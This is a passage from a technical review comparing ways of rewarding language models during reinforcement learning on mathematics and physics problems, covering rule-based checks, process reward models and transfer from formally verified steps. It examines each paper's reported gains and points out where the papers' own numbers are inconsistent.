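A passed check gives full marks on its dimension whatever the learned score. If the block problem used this rule, version (d) would get full marks for both mathematics and physics, even if the reward model had given it a low score for the wrong length. For partial checks, this rule is riskier than a gate because it discards the learned score when a wrong step passes the check.

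The last row is stranger because the formula, as printed, gives a violated constraint a slightly higher score than an unavailable check. Qu and colleagues say they wanted to limit the influence of a failed check and let the learned score dominate, but the formula adds to the learned score when a check fails. For a given s, any penalty must therefore come through the weights. This is possible because the reward model receives the check results as input before setting the weights, and the weights need not add up to a fixed total.

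It isn't clear that they do. The reward model learned its weights from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose prompts encouraged higher weights for dimensions that a program can verify, and a violated constraint is one that a program could verify. If its weight were 0.9 and the weight of an unavailable check were 0.5, the violation would contribute 0.25 to the reward and the unavailable check 0.10. The two models also had the check results when they rated the training examples, so the reward model may have learned to give a lower s to the kinds of solution that fail. A satisfied check still contributes far more than a violated one, unless the weights reverse the order.

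Qu and colleagues also compared the two signals on 500 solutions, counting a learned score of at least 0.8 as a pass.

| | Learned score passes | Learned score fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checks pass | 166 | 25 |
| Checks fail or can't run | 158 | 151 |

In the 25 cases at the top right, the rule overrides a low score from the reward model. Qu and colleagues interpret the 158 cases at the bottom left as sound reasoning that failed on a technicality. Some may be, but the reward model could also have overrated flawed reasoning, and the comparison includes no expert judgement of which signal was right.

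### What QuantumQA's checks added

The table shows scores on multi-step problems for Qwen3-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.512 |
| Supervised training on QuantumQA | 0.621 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the full reward | 0.680 |
| Without the instruction-following dimension | 0.654 |
| With equal, fixed weights | 0.645 |
| Without the physics checker | 0.640 |
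| Without the mathematics checker | 0.636 |
| With a general preference model as the reward | 0.600 |

Removing either checker lowers performance by about 0.04, which is most of the 0.059 gain over supervised training. But removing the instruction-following dimension, which has no checker, lowers it by 0.026, so part of each loss may come from changing a tuned reward rather than from losing the checker. None of these runs removed both checkers at once, so their joint contribution wasn't measured. Training with the preference model did worse than using no reinforcement learning.

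The gains extend to other models and tests. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.517 after supervised training to 0.614. An 8B model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained less, from 0.579 to 0.608. On the quantum mechanics questions in two outside benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.418 to 0.466 on one and from 0.352 to 0.423 on the other.

The main score comes from a model judge, Qwen3-Max, which also helped write the dataset. On 100 responses graded by four experts, the judge's ranking agreed well with theirs (the correlation was 0.84 for multi-step problems). Its marks on those problems differed from the experts' by about half a point on a five-point scale.

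A blind human review of 100 problems gives more direct evidence:

| Result | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48% | 62% |
| Logical or physical error | 41% | 28% |
| Calculation error | 11% | 10% |

Calculation errors hardly changed, although one of the checkers targets them. The improvement came from fewer logical and physical errors, a category that includes both violations the scripts can detect and mistakes they can't, so we can't tell from the review whether the policy got better at choosing the right physics or only at satisfying the constraints. With 100 problems, a drop of 13 points is also close to what chance could produce.

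### Ranking within bands

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the band rule in HERO, a system from Meta. The check compares a final mathematics answer with the answer key, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scores the whole solution. HERO also gives more weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely.

Rule-based checkers and learned reward models have opposite weaknesses. Tao and colleagues tested both on 750 answers that are hard to compare with an answer key. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4 percent of the right ones. At its most lenient setting, the reward model accepted 91.7 percent of the right answers and 46.4 percent of the wrong ones. The bands keep answers that pass the check above those that fail, and the reward model ranks the failures, some of which are correct answers in an unusual form.

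They trained two policies on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. GPT models judged the tests with hard-to-check answers.

| Policy | Reward | Tests with easily checked answers | Tests with hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Learned score only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| 4 billion | Answer check only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| 4 billion | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 billion | Learned score only | 38.1% | 28.7% |
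| 8 billion | Answer check only | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| 8 billion | HERO | 40.1% | 32.6% |

The 8-billion-parameter policy comes from a weaker model family. HERO has the best average in every column, but on one of the two hard-to-check tests this policy scored 31.6 percent with the answer check alone and 28.4 percent with HERO.

Tao and colleagues also compared the bands with weighted sums, using the 4-billion-parameter policy. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the check, the policy averaged 55.9 to 58.7 percent on the easily checked tests, no real improvement over the check alone. On the hard-to-check test in this comparison, the weighted sums scored 60.2 to 61.4 percent and the check alone scored 61.0, while HERO scored 73.2. Without its extra weight on some problems, HERO scored 69.4 percent, so most of the gain comes from the bands.

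The scale of the learned score may explain part of the gap. In some runs that used only the learned score, its average rose above 30. Without rescaling, scores that large outweigh a check worth 0 or 1, even when the check has a weight of 0.9. The learned score also needs restraining because, when those runs trained on problems with hard-to-check answers, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75 percent to nearly zero within 150 updates while the score kept rising. The results for the learned score alone must come from before such a collapse, since they include 79.6 percent on MATH-500 with the same kind of training data.

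The bands limit the learned score's influence only in groups that contain both passes and failures. If every solution fails, all the rewards lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but GRPO rescales these small differences to the usual size, so the learned score determines the whole update. Much of the benefit seems to arise in this case. Using learned scores only among the failures raised accuracy on the hard-to-check test from 62.2 to 68.4 percent. A 72-billion-parameter reward model brought no clear further gain.

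### Using the reward model only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* sets explicit rules for when to use the answer check and when to use the PRM. If a group contains both right and wrong final answers, training uses only the answer check. If all the answers are right, the group has no effect on training. If all are wrong, training uses the PRM, and each step's credit is the sum of its own PRM score and those of all later steps, normalised across the group.

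Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6 percent of problems in the MATH dataset, and it still did so on 39.9 percent after one pass through the data.

The table gives that policy's average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The PRM has 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Answer check only, with a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6% |
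| PRM only, one combined score per solution | 10.0% |
| The same, used only when every answer fails | 26.7% |
| PRM only, step by step | 21.7% |
| The same, used only when every answer fails (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Using the PRM only on failed groups matters more than how the program uses the PRM's scores. The paper also reports that adding the answer reward to every step's PRM score, at several weights, gave no consistent improvement.

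The gain over ordinary GRPO is 3.0 points, and 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter policy, from 42.0 to 43.6 percent. The abstract reports improvements of "about 20% and 12%", which are averages of relative gains, so a rise in accuracy from 15.1 to 27.7 percent on one test counts as an 84 percent improvement. The corrected version of GRPO, which needs no PRM, achieves more than half of the smaller policy's gain.

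Summing later scores can also favour longer solutions. Suppose two failed solutions have five steps and two steps, and the PRM gives every step 0.9. The sums are 4.5, 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 for the longer solution and 1.8 and 0.9 for the shorter one, with an average of 2.3. Training would reinforce the first three steps of the longer solution and discourage both steps of the shorter one, although the PRM rated them all the same. *VeriGate* includes a proof that adding a constant to all the sums, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes nothing, but the proof doesn't cover this case because extra steps don't shift or scale all the sums equally.

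The rule also requires an answer key. If partial checks replaced the key, version (d) would count as a success, and including it in a group would switch the PRM off.

### Combining an answer check with step checks

The weighted sum did poorly in both of those comparisons, but it can work when programs supply both parts. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* uses no learned score and sets the reward to wE + (1 − w)P, where E is 1 for a right answer and P is a weighted total of the step checks passed, at most 1. Steps that no check covers don't count against the solution, but a solution with nothing to check gets P = 0.

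For the first 50 of 500 updates, w is 1, so only the answer counts. After that, the program draws a random w between 0 and 1 for each problem and uses it for all the solutions in that problem's group.

| Policy | No training | Answer reward only | With a model judge of steps | With program checks of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.8% | 45.0% | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| 9 billion | 45.6% | 51.4% | – | 53.7% |

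These are averages over five tests in mathematics, coding, visual reasoning and answering questions from several documents. The mathematics tests are small, and the 4-billion-parameter policy's gain on the 2025 AIME is two more problems out of 30. The question-answering gain, from 57.7 to 60.2 percent, is more reliable because that test has 7,405 questions. On the same test, a policy rewarded only for finding the right evidence scored 47.3 percent, barely above the untrained model's 46.8 percent. As in the risk-of-bias experiments, step rewards helped only when combined with the answer reward.

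In mathematics, the step checks cover only arithmetic. In an example from the paper, the program confirms four sums but doesn't check the divisibility argument, the formula for the tenth term, or whether the list of cases is complete.

Version (d) contains no arithmetic mistakes, so it would have P = 1 and E = 0 and get a reward of 1 − w. A solution that reached the right answer but passed only half of its checks would get w + (1 − w)/2. Version (d) gets the higher reward whenever w is below 1/3, as it is for about a third of the problems after the 50th update. A fixed weight above 1/3 would prevent this, but version (d) would still get a higher reward than a wrong solution with an arithmetic mistake.

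More demanding step checks could reduce that reward. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) also rewards consistent reasoning whether or not the final answer is right, using tests built from 147 templates for physical laws. A model first translates the reasoning into code, and it may silently correct errors as it does so, as described earlier. One kind of test changes an input and checks that the output changes as it should. Lengthening the rough patch should reduce the spring's compression, but the formula in version (d) doesn't include the patch's length, so its answer would stay at 0.148 m and fail the test.

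## Training a reward model on errors that pass every check

When a wrong solution passes every check, only the learned reward model can rank it below the correct one. An ordinary process reward model (PRM) learns from all kinds of mistakes, including arithmetic slips that automated checks would catch anyway. Zi and colleagues train theirs mainly on mistakes that pass those checks.

They split the correctness of a step into two properties:

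- **Validity (V).** The step has the right format, its calculation is correct and its units are consistent. The schema checker decides this.
- **Groundedness (G).** The step uses the right principle and the right quantities. A 7-billion-parameter PRM estimates this.

The PRM estimates P(G = 1 | V = 1), the probability that a step is grounded given that it is valid. For the kinds of step the checker can't run, the training data also include ordinary execution errors.

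### Making a wrong step that passes

The training set contains 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 wrong ones, all from mathematics problems. The team makes them as follows:

1. A language model writes solutions in the schema. The team keeps those with right final answers, and GPT-5.2 reviews each step.
2. GPT-5.2 proposes one change to a correct step, either a different operation from the same domain or a different input with the same unit and data type.
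3. The checker's engine runs the changed step and fills in the new value and unit, so the step is valid by construction.
4. The changed step enters the training set as a wrong step, paired with the original.

Applied to the block problem, this could produce two pairs:

| Step | Operation and inputs | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 3 | *calc_work* on the friction force (1.225 N) and d (0.80 m) | 0.98 J | grounded |
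| Line 3, input changed | *calc_work* on the friction force (1.225 N) and h (1.2 m) | 1.47 J | ungrounded |
| Line 4 | *subtract* 0.98 J from 5.88 J | 4.90 J | grounded |
| Line 4, operation changed | *add* 0.98 J to 5.88 J | 6.86 J | ungrounded |

The changed line 3 is version (d), and the changed line 4 is version (b). Version (b) passes only because this checker has no energy bound. With one, the checker would reject this version, and the PRM would no longer need to be trained on examples like it. The choice of training errors therefore depends on which checks run first.

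Neither kind of change produces version (e), because its mistake is a false assumption in line 1 and a missing friction term. Both kinds start from a step the engine can run, and the engine can't run line 1.

### The ranking loss and the search

Let R⁺ be the PRM's score for the correct step and R⁻ its score for the changed one, both between 0 and 1. The loss for the pair is

L = max(0, 0.5 − (R⁺ − R⁻)).

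If the PRM gives the correct line 3 a score of 0.6 and version (d)'s line 3 a score of 0.8, the loss is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Training then raises the correct step's score relative to the other until it leads by at least 0.5.

The loss constrains only the gap between the two scores in a pair, so 0.9 and 0.4 bring it to zero just as 0.6 and 0.1 do. A score of 0.6 therefore need not mean the same thing for two different steps. This could matter during search, which compares totals across different steps.

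The search keeps eight partial solutions at a time and extends them one step at a time:

1. The policy, also a 7-billion-parameter model, writes four possible next steps for each partial solution, 32 in all.
2. The checker discards the steps that fail, about 28 percent of them on average.
3. The PRM scores the remaining 23 or so.
4. The program adds the logarithm of each score to the running total and keeps the eight partial solutions with the highest totals.

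Running the checker first also saves computation, since scoring a step with the PRM takes roughly 300 times as many operations as checking it.

### What the checker and the special training add

The ProcessBench benchmark tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. In the best-of-8 test, a 7-billion-parameter policy generates eight candidate solutions to each problem from six mathematics benchmarks, and each method selects one. All the PRMs in the table have 7 billion parameters.

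| Method | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues' PRM without the checker | 68.8 | 47.8% |
| The same PRM with the checker | 74.2 | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 73.5 | 46.8% |
| R-PRM | 70.4 | 49.4% |
| Majority vote | – | 48.1% |

Without the checker, the PRM does slightly worse than a majority vote. This is unsurprising, since its training pairs contain few of the calculation errors that the checker would have removed. With the checker, it scores best in both columns, but its lead on ProcessBench is only 0.7 points. It also fails to locate the first error in 26 to 43 percent of flawed solutions, depending on the part of the benchmark.

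The comparison omits some stronger PRMs. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports ProcessBench averages of 75.0 and 76.0 for two 7-billion-parameter PRMs that use no symbolic checker. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM at 78.3.

Zi and colleagues also added the parts of their system one at a time. With the checker in place, ordinary PRM training raised F1 by 3.4 points, and training on check-passing errors added another 3.8. This is the best evidence that such errors make useful training data. But Zi and colleagues didn't combine their checker with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, so an existing PRM might gain as much from the checker.

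Both kinds of change seem to be necessary. A PRM trained only on changed operations scored 71.2 on ProcessBench, and one trained only on changed inputs scored 70.9. Training on an even mixture raised the score to 75.4, although the main results give 74.2 for what appears to be the same system.

The paper's text and tables disagree in other places too, and the tables look more reliable:

- On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, the text reports a rise from 62.1 to 69.8 when the checker is added, and the table a rise from 62.6 to 68.9. The table's scores follow from the accuracies printed beside them.
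- The text says that, for the same computation, the checker lets the search keep 14 partial solutions instead of 8, or 28 instead of 16. The table gives 11 and 22. Discarding 28 percent of candidates allows a search 1/0.72 = 1.39 times as wide, which matches the table.
- For the wider search, the text reports a gain of 4.5 points on MATH, and the table shows 3.3, from 82.3 to 85.6 percent.

In the comparison with plain Python described earlier, the full system solved 78 percent of the 100 long problems and the Python version solved 67 percent.

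These tests hardly exercise the unit check, because most quantities in mathematics problems have no units. In a problem about pure numbers, almost any quantity can replace any other without failing the check, so many of the errors in the training data may be easier to recognise than a confusion between two lengths such as h and d.

For science questions, Zi and colleagues trained the PRM further on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong examples from SciBench, a collection of university problems. Adding the checker then raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. They conclude that models' failures in physics come mostly from structural and dimensional errors, such as incorrect unit conversions. The 3.6-point gain doesn't establish that, because the remaining failures could have other causes.

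### Who decides that a step is ungrounded

The engine guarantees that a changed step is valid, but the label "ungrounded" depends on GPT-5.2's proposal. For example, if a problem has two blocks of equal mass, replacing one mass with the other gives a step with the same result.

Some changed steps are true. In one of the paper's examples, a problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, which is 9 J. The changed step correctly calculates the object's momentum, 6 kg·m/s, but this doesn't answer the question. In a longer problem about a collision, the solver might need that same step, so the label depends on a judgement about whether the step leads toward the answer.

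Zi and colleagues suggest two ways to replace GPT-5.2. A script could swap inputs at random, though more of the changes would probably be harmless. The team could also collect solutions that pass the checker but reach a wrong answer, although a wrong answer doesn't reveal which step was at fault.

In formal logic, a program can check whether a step is labeled correctly. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, change one step in a verified chain of deductions. For most types of error, a symbolic prover then confirms that the new conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. The prover also recomputes the later steps so that they follow from the mistake. Training an 8-billion-parameter process reward model on these chains raised best-of-8 accuracy on logic problems from 52.8 to 59.1 percent. The training transferred weakly to mathematics,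 where the ProcessBench average rose from 4.1 to 19.2.

The prover can do this because the problem is already in formal notation. For the block problem, it would need a formal statement that friction acts over the length d. A program could then reject version (d) directly, without a PRM trained to spot it.

Another approach adapts the errors to the PRM's current weaknesses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one 8-billion-parameter model to alter correct steps so that a second one, the PRM, accepts them, while training the PRM to catch them. A program labels each altered step by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution, so it may label a sound alternative as wrong.

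Juneja and colleagues also used their PRM as a reward, which Zi and colleagues did not. They trained a 12-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, and it reached 86.8 percent accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 80.0 percent when trained with an outcome reward. On JEEBench, which draws on an Indian engineering entrance exam, the policy scored 58.6 percent with the PRM and 48.2 percent with the outcome reward.

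The PRM still accepted steps that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using the alternating series test on a series that doesn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the error-writing model rarely produces this kind of mistake. A similar mistake in physics is to assume that mechanical energy is conserved where friction acts, as in version (e).

### Physics rewards without mechanical checks

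Dong and colleagues trained their physics process reward model, PhysPRM, without a symbolic checker. Gemini-2.5-Flash labelled each step by comparing it with a reference solution. To confirm that a step was wrong, they had a model continue the solution from that step four times, and kept the label only if all four continuations failed to reach the right answer. The resulting dataset has about 30,000 examples.

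On 1,962 examples with human-verified labels, PhysPRM achieved an average F1 of 89.0 for classifying steps, compared with 76.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. It accepted only 3 to 5 percent of the wrong steps in each of the four error categories, so it detected mistakes about forces or physical laws about as reliably as calculation errors. It wrongly rejected 7.5 percent of correct steps.

The four-continuation filter probably makes the test easier. It removes any error that a solver can recover from, and it may remove errors that barely change the answer, like the one in version (e).

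Only 169 of the 1,346 wrong steps in this test (13 percent) are calculation errors, and the rest are mistakes in the physics. This conflicts with Zi and colleagues' view that structural and dimensional errors dominate. However, the solutions came from models with at least 32 billion parameters, and smaller models may miscalculate more often. If the proportion is typical, a checker of units and arithmetic would leave most errors in physics solutions for the PRM to detect.

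Using PhysPRM to choose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy gave an average accuracy of 46.0 percent on seven physics tests, compared with 37.5 percent for a single attempt. Dong and colleagues didn't compare this with a majority vote, which needs no PRM and raised accuracy by 7 points in Zi and colleagues' mathematics tests. PhysPRM writes a critique of every step, so it takes about 15.6 seconds per step, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM takes 0.5. But when the team left the critiques out of training, F1 fell by more than 20 points on each of three parts of the test.

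*Reason, Reward, Refine* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o instead of a PRM to judge solutions while training small policies. GPT-4o compares a solution with the reference and finds the first wrong step. If that is step e of n, the reward is e/(n + 1), and a solution without errors gets 1. Version (d) has its mistake in line 3 of five, so it would get 3/6 = 0.50. Adding five trivial but correct lines before the mistake would raise that to 8/11 = 0.73.

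The policy then receives feedback on the error and tries again, and training reinforces the second attempt according to its reward. For a calculation error, the feedback includes the output of a Python program, but the reward does not use Python.

| Policy | Parameters | Average accuracy on five physics tests | Wrong solutions with a calculation error | Wrong solutions with a conceptual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
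| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 32.5 → 53.9% | 55.0 → 27.5% | 89.7 → 68.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 46.1 → 58.5% | 52.1 → 31.4% | 38.6 → 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 44.8 → 64.4% | 37.8 → 38.5% | 73.8 → 42.7% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 3.8 billion | 50.5 → 61.5% | 56.9 → 23.5% | 50.8 → 56.7% |

The first figure in each pair is for the original model with ordinary prompting. The last two columns are shares of wrong solutions, so they can rise even when errors become rarer. On PhysicsQA, the test that Jaiswal and colleagues used for this analysis, the Phi model's conceptual errors fell from roughly 34 to 27 percent of all problems. The Qwen model's conceptual errors rose from roughly 27 to 33 percent, although the model solved many more problems. Jaiswal and colleagues note that the policy may not apply a principle correctly even when it is given the right one. They also acknowledge that systematic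 mistakes by GPT-4o would corrupt both the reward and the feedback without showing in the accuracy figures. They didn't compare their method with reinforcement learning on final answers, so how much the step reward contributed is unknown.

*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* adds a reward for groundedness to its program checks and trains a policy on both. Before solving a problem, the policy lists the objects, constraints and governing equations. From this list and a reference version, GPT-4o-mini extracts which law applies to which quantities, which equations share a variable, and what each equation assumes. The reward measures how well the two extractions match. If the reference for version (e)'s problem included friction under the spring, a policy that left it out would lose reward even though its algebra was consistent.

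An 8-billion-parameter policy trained only on final answers scored 32.8 percent on a physics benchmark. Adding the groundedness reward gave 44.0 percent, adding the program checks instead gave 45.3 percent, and adding both gave 47.9 percent. Part of the gain comes from first training the policy to imitate solutions in the new format, since a policy trained with both rewards but without that stage scored 37.3 percent. The groundedness reward requires a reference description of every training problem, which Zi and colleagues' PRM doesn't need once it is trained.

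## Whether training on checkable steps improves judgment of other steps

Reference descriptions and human labels are expensive, but a program can label thousands of checkable steps. Training a process reward model (PRM) on those labels would be far more useful if it also made the PRM better at judging steps that no program can check, such as the decision to ignore friction.

### Why accuracy on checked steps may not carry over

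The steps a program can label are not a random sample of all steps. Suppose a program can check all 800 calculations in a set of 1,000 steps, but none of the other 200 steps, which are modelling decisions. A process reward model classifies 760 of the calculations correctly (95 percent) but only 104 of the modelling decisions (52 percent, about what guessing would give). Its overall accuracy is 86.4 percent, but a developer who has only the program's labels would measure 95 percent.

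The gap matters more for whole solutions. If a solution has four calculations and one modelling decision, and the PRM's mistakes are independent, it judges all five steps correctly 0.95⁴ × 0.52 = 42 percent of the time. The developer would expect 0.95⁵ = 77 percent. Since a program can check the calculations, the PRM is needed mainly for the modelling decisions, where its accuracy is close to chance.

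Labelling more calculations makes the 95 percent figure more precise but doesn't help estimate the 52 percent figure. From the checked steps alone, the developer can conclude only that overall accuracy is between 76 percent (if the PRM gets every modelling decision wrong) and 96 percent (if it gets them all right).

The checked sample contains no modelling decisions, so reweighting can't correct it the way it can correct a poll that reached too few young people. Training on errors that pass every check narrows the gap between checked and unchecked steps a little, but those errors still start from steps that a program can run. The direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the unchecked steps.

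Training on checkable steps could still improve judgment of other steps, because judging calculations and judging modelling decisions may draw on some of the same skills. Experiments can test whether they do.

### FoVer: labels from logic and proof software

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test. In its method, FoVer, language models write solutions in formal notation, and software then labels each step.

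For logic problems, steps are checked with Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Suppose a solution has established B and "A implies B", and concludes C. Z3 is given the two premises and "not C", and finds that all three can hold at once, so C doesn't follow and the step is wrong. For school-level word problems, the proof assistant Isabelle checks each step of a formal proof that the answer is right.

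The dataset has 40,000 steps, half from each kind of problem, and half of the steps are wrong. Kamoi and colleagues used it to train two PRMs, one from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and one from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They tested the PRMs on problems in ordinary language. The table compares each PRM with the same model before this training.

| Test | Measure | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
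|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (steps in mathematics) | AUROC | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
| Mathematics, four tests | Best-of-7 | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| Logic in words, two tests | Best-of-7 | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Natural-language inference, two tests | Best-of-7 | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, three tasks | Best-of-7 | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | Best-of-7 | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |

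AUROC is the probability, here in percent, that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50. Best-of-7 is how often the solution the PRM picks from seven is correct. Natural-language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The BIG-Bench Hard tasks are finding a free slot in someone's day, tracking objects as people swap them, and sorting words. MMLU-Pro is a set of college-level exam questions.

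Training on formal steps clearly helps with mathematics steps written in words. It raised both PRMs' ProcessBench scores by about 10 points, but raised best-of-7 accuracy in mathematics by less than 2 points. On the tasks furthest from the training data, the Llama PRM gained a lot on two and lost 2 points on MMLU-Pro, which is only five questions out of 250. None of the Qwen PRM's gains on these tasks was statistically significant.

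Chi and Wang ran a similar experiment, but different distant tasks benefited. They too tested a Llama PRM with 8 billion parameters, using training errors from a symbolic prover. It raised accuracy on the non-mathematical part of MMLU-Pro from 49.8 to 58.4 percent. It gained 0.5 points on tracking swapped objects, where FoVer's PRM gained 6.

Increasing the number of formal labels may not help much. A Llama PRM trained on 10,000 of FoVer's steps did about as well as one trained on all 40,000. The training also helped less when the starting model was stronger. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the average over five tests rose only from 86.5 to 87.2 percent.

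The PRM also learned the software's standard of exactness. One solution correctly narrowed an unknown integer x to 4.2 < x < 5.44, rounding 5.444… to 5.44. The rounding doesn't affect the answer, x = 5, but training lowered the PRM's score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68. A PRM that penalizes rounding could also mark down "0.157 m" in the block problem, as Zi and colleagues' checker would. Because nearly every number in physics is rounded, this could often cause false rejects.

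### Whether theory can guarantee transfer

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain FoVer's results with a PAC-Bayesian bound. A bound of this type limits a trained model's error on new data, and the limit is looser the further training has moved the model from a starting point fixed in advance. Theirs has roughly this form:

error on new tasks ≤ error on training steps + Δ + D + 2DL + terms that shrink as the training set grows.

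Δ is the share of steps that the software labels wrongly, and L measures how sharply the PRM's score can change between similar steps. D is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of training steps and new steps, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of steps. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

In the example with 1,000 steps, the training data contain only calculations, while modelling decisions make up 20 percent of the new steps, so D = 0.2. Even with perfect labels, unlimited data and L = 0, the bound is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. This is no better than assuming that the PRM gets every modelling decision wrong, which gives an error of 0.24. For the modelling decisions alone, which matter most here, D = 1 and the bound is above 1. Since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound puts no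 limit on the PRM's error on these steps.

FoVer has the same problem. Its training steps are in formal notation and its test steps are in English, so D should be close to 1. Rahman and Alsharari use values for D from 0.05 to 0.30 without explaining how they measured them.

The distance D also compares only the steps, not their labels. Even when D is 0, Isabelle could reject a rounded number that a physics teacher would accept. A valid bound needs another term for such differences, and estimating it would require labels from the new domain.

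The reported numbers don't fit the theorem either. At D = 0.30, the paper gives a bound of 0.252, but the formula adds only nonnegative terms to D, so the bound can't be below 0.30. The paper also reports that the PRM judges 78.6 percent of ProcessBench steps correctly, an error of 21.4 percent, while another table gives its error as 7.8 percent and the bound as 15.2 percent. These figures don't support the paper's claim that its bound is tight to within a factor of about two. For now, the evidence for transfer has to come from experiments.

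### Judges that learn from checkable answers

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, train a judge first and then use it to reward a policy. Their method, RLLM, works as follows:

1. The policy, which has 1.7 billion parameters, writes 16 answers to each of a set of problems in mathematics and physics.
2. A 120-billion-parameter model labels each answer as right or wrong, because the answers are too complicated for a rule-based checker.
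3. A 32-billion-parameter judge reasons about each answer and gives a verdict. Reinforcement learning rewards verdicts that match the labels.
4. The judge then scores the policy's answers to 3,000 mathematics problems, without seeing the correct answers, and the policy trains on those scores.

The table shows the policy's accuracy after training with different judges. An "untrained" judge is an ordinary language model with instructions to judge.

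| Judge | Mathematics, five tests | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| 1.7 billion, untrained | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| 32 billion, untrained | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| 32 billion, trained on this policy's answers | 43.4% | 18.8% |
| 32 billion, trained on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | 41.1% | – |
| 32 billion, trained on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model | 40.4% | – |

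The physics column measures transfer for the policy, which trained only on mathematics. It is weaker evidence about the judge, because the judge's training problems included physics. The trained judge did best, but it beat the small untrained one by only about 1 point. The test scores only final answers, so better algebra could explain the gain.

The last two rows show that the selection problem can arise even when only the model writing the answers changes. Both judges became more accurate on answers like those they had trained on, but the policy learned slightly less from these judges than from the untrained one. If accuracy doesn't carry over from one model's answers to another's, it seems unlikely to carry over reliably from calculations to modelling decisions.

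Aggarwal and colleagues present RLLM as a single method for tasks with and without checkable answers. When they applied it to open-ended chat, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5 to 43.9 percent. But the judge was a 1.7-billion-parameter model that hadn't been trained to judge, and they leave training a judge for such tasks to future work. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether learning from checkable answers makes a judge better at tasks that have none. *J1* (2025), the training recipe they build on, doesn't isolate this effect either, because it trains the judge on both kinds of task.

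Training on more checkable problems doesn't seem to make up for a lack of reward on uncheckable ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. Rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9 percent. Training on chat prompts with a learned reward model raised it to 61.2 percent and improved mathematics almost as much as the mathematics training did. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored 30.3 percent on AlpacaEval. These scores measure which responses another model prefers, so they are indirect evidence about scientific judgment.

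### Rewarding every move in a game

*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a policy's steps directly, without training a reward model. It uses three puzzles for which a program can compute the best moves: Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets), Sudoku and Minesweeper. A move earns 1 if it is among the program's best moves, 0 if it is legal but not among them, and −1 if it is illegal. The program does not check the reasoning behind the move.

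On the puzzles themselves, this method works much better than rewarding only a win. A 4-billion-parameter policy solved 80.6 percent of Sudoku puzzles with this method and 29.0 percent when only wins were rewarded. To measure transfer, Yuan and colleagues trained three copies of the base model on mathematics and also trained two of them on the puzzles.

| Test | Mathematics only | With puzzles, outcome reward | With puzzles, step rewards |
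|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.1% | 17.7% | 22.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 19.4% | 17.2% | 19.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 43.7% | 54.2% | 58.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 35.5% | 38.1% | 38.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.6% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| Average, including two more mathematics tests | 49.3% | 51.3% | 52.8% |

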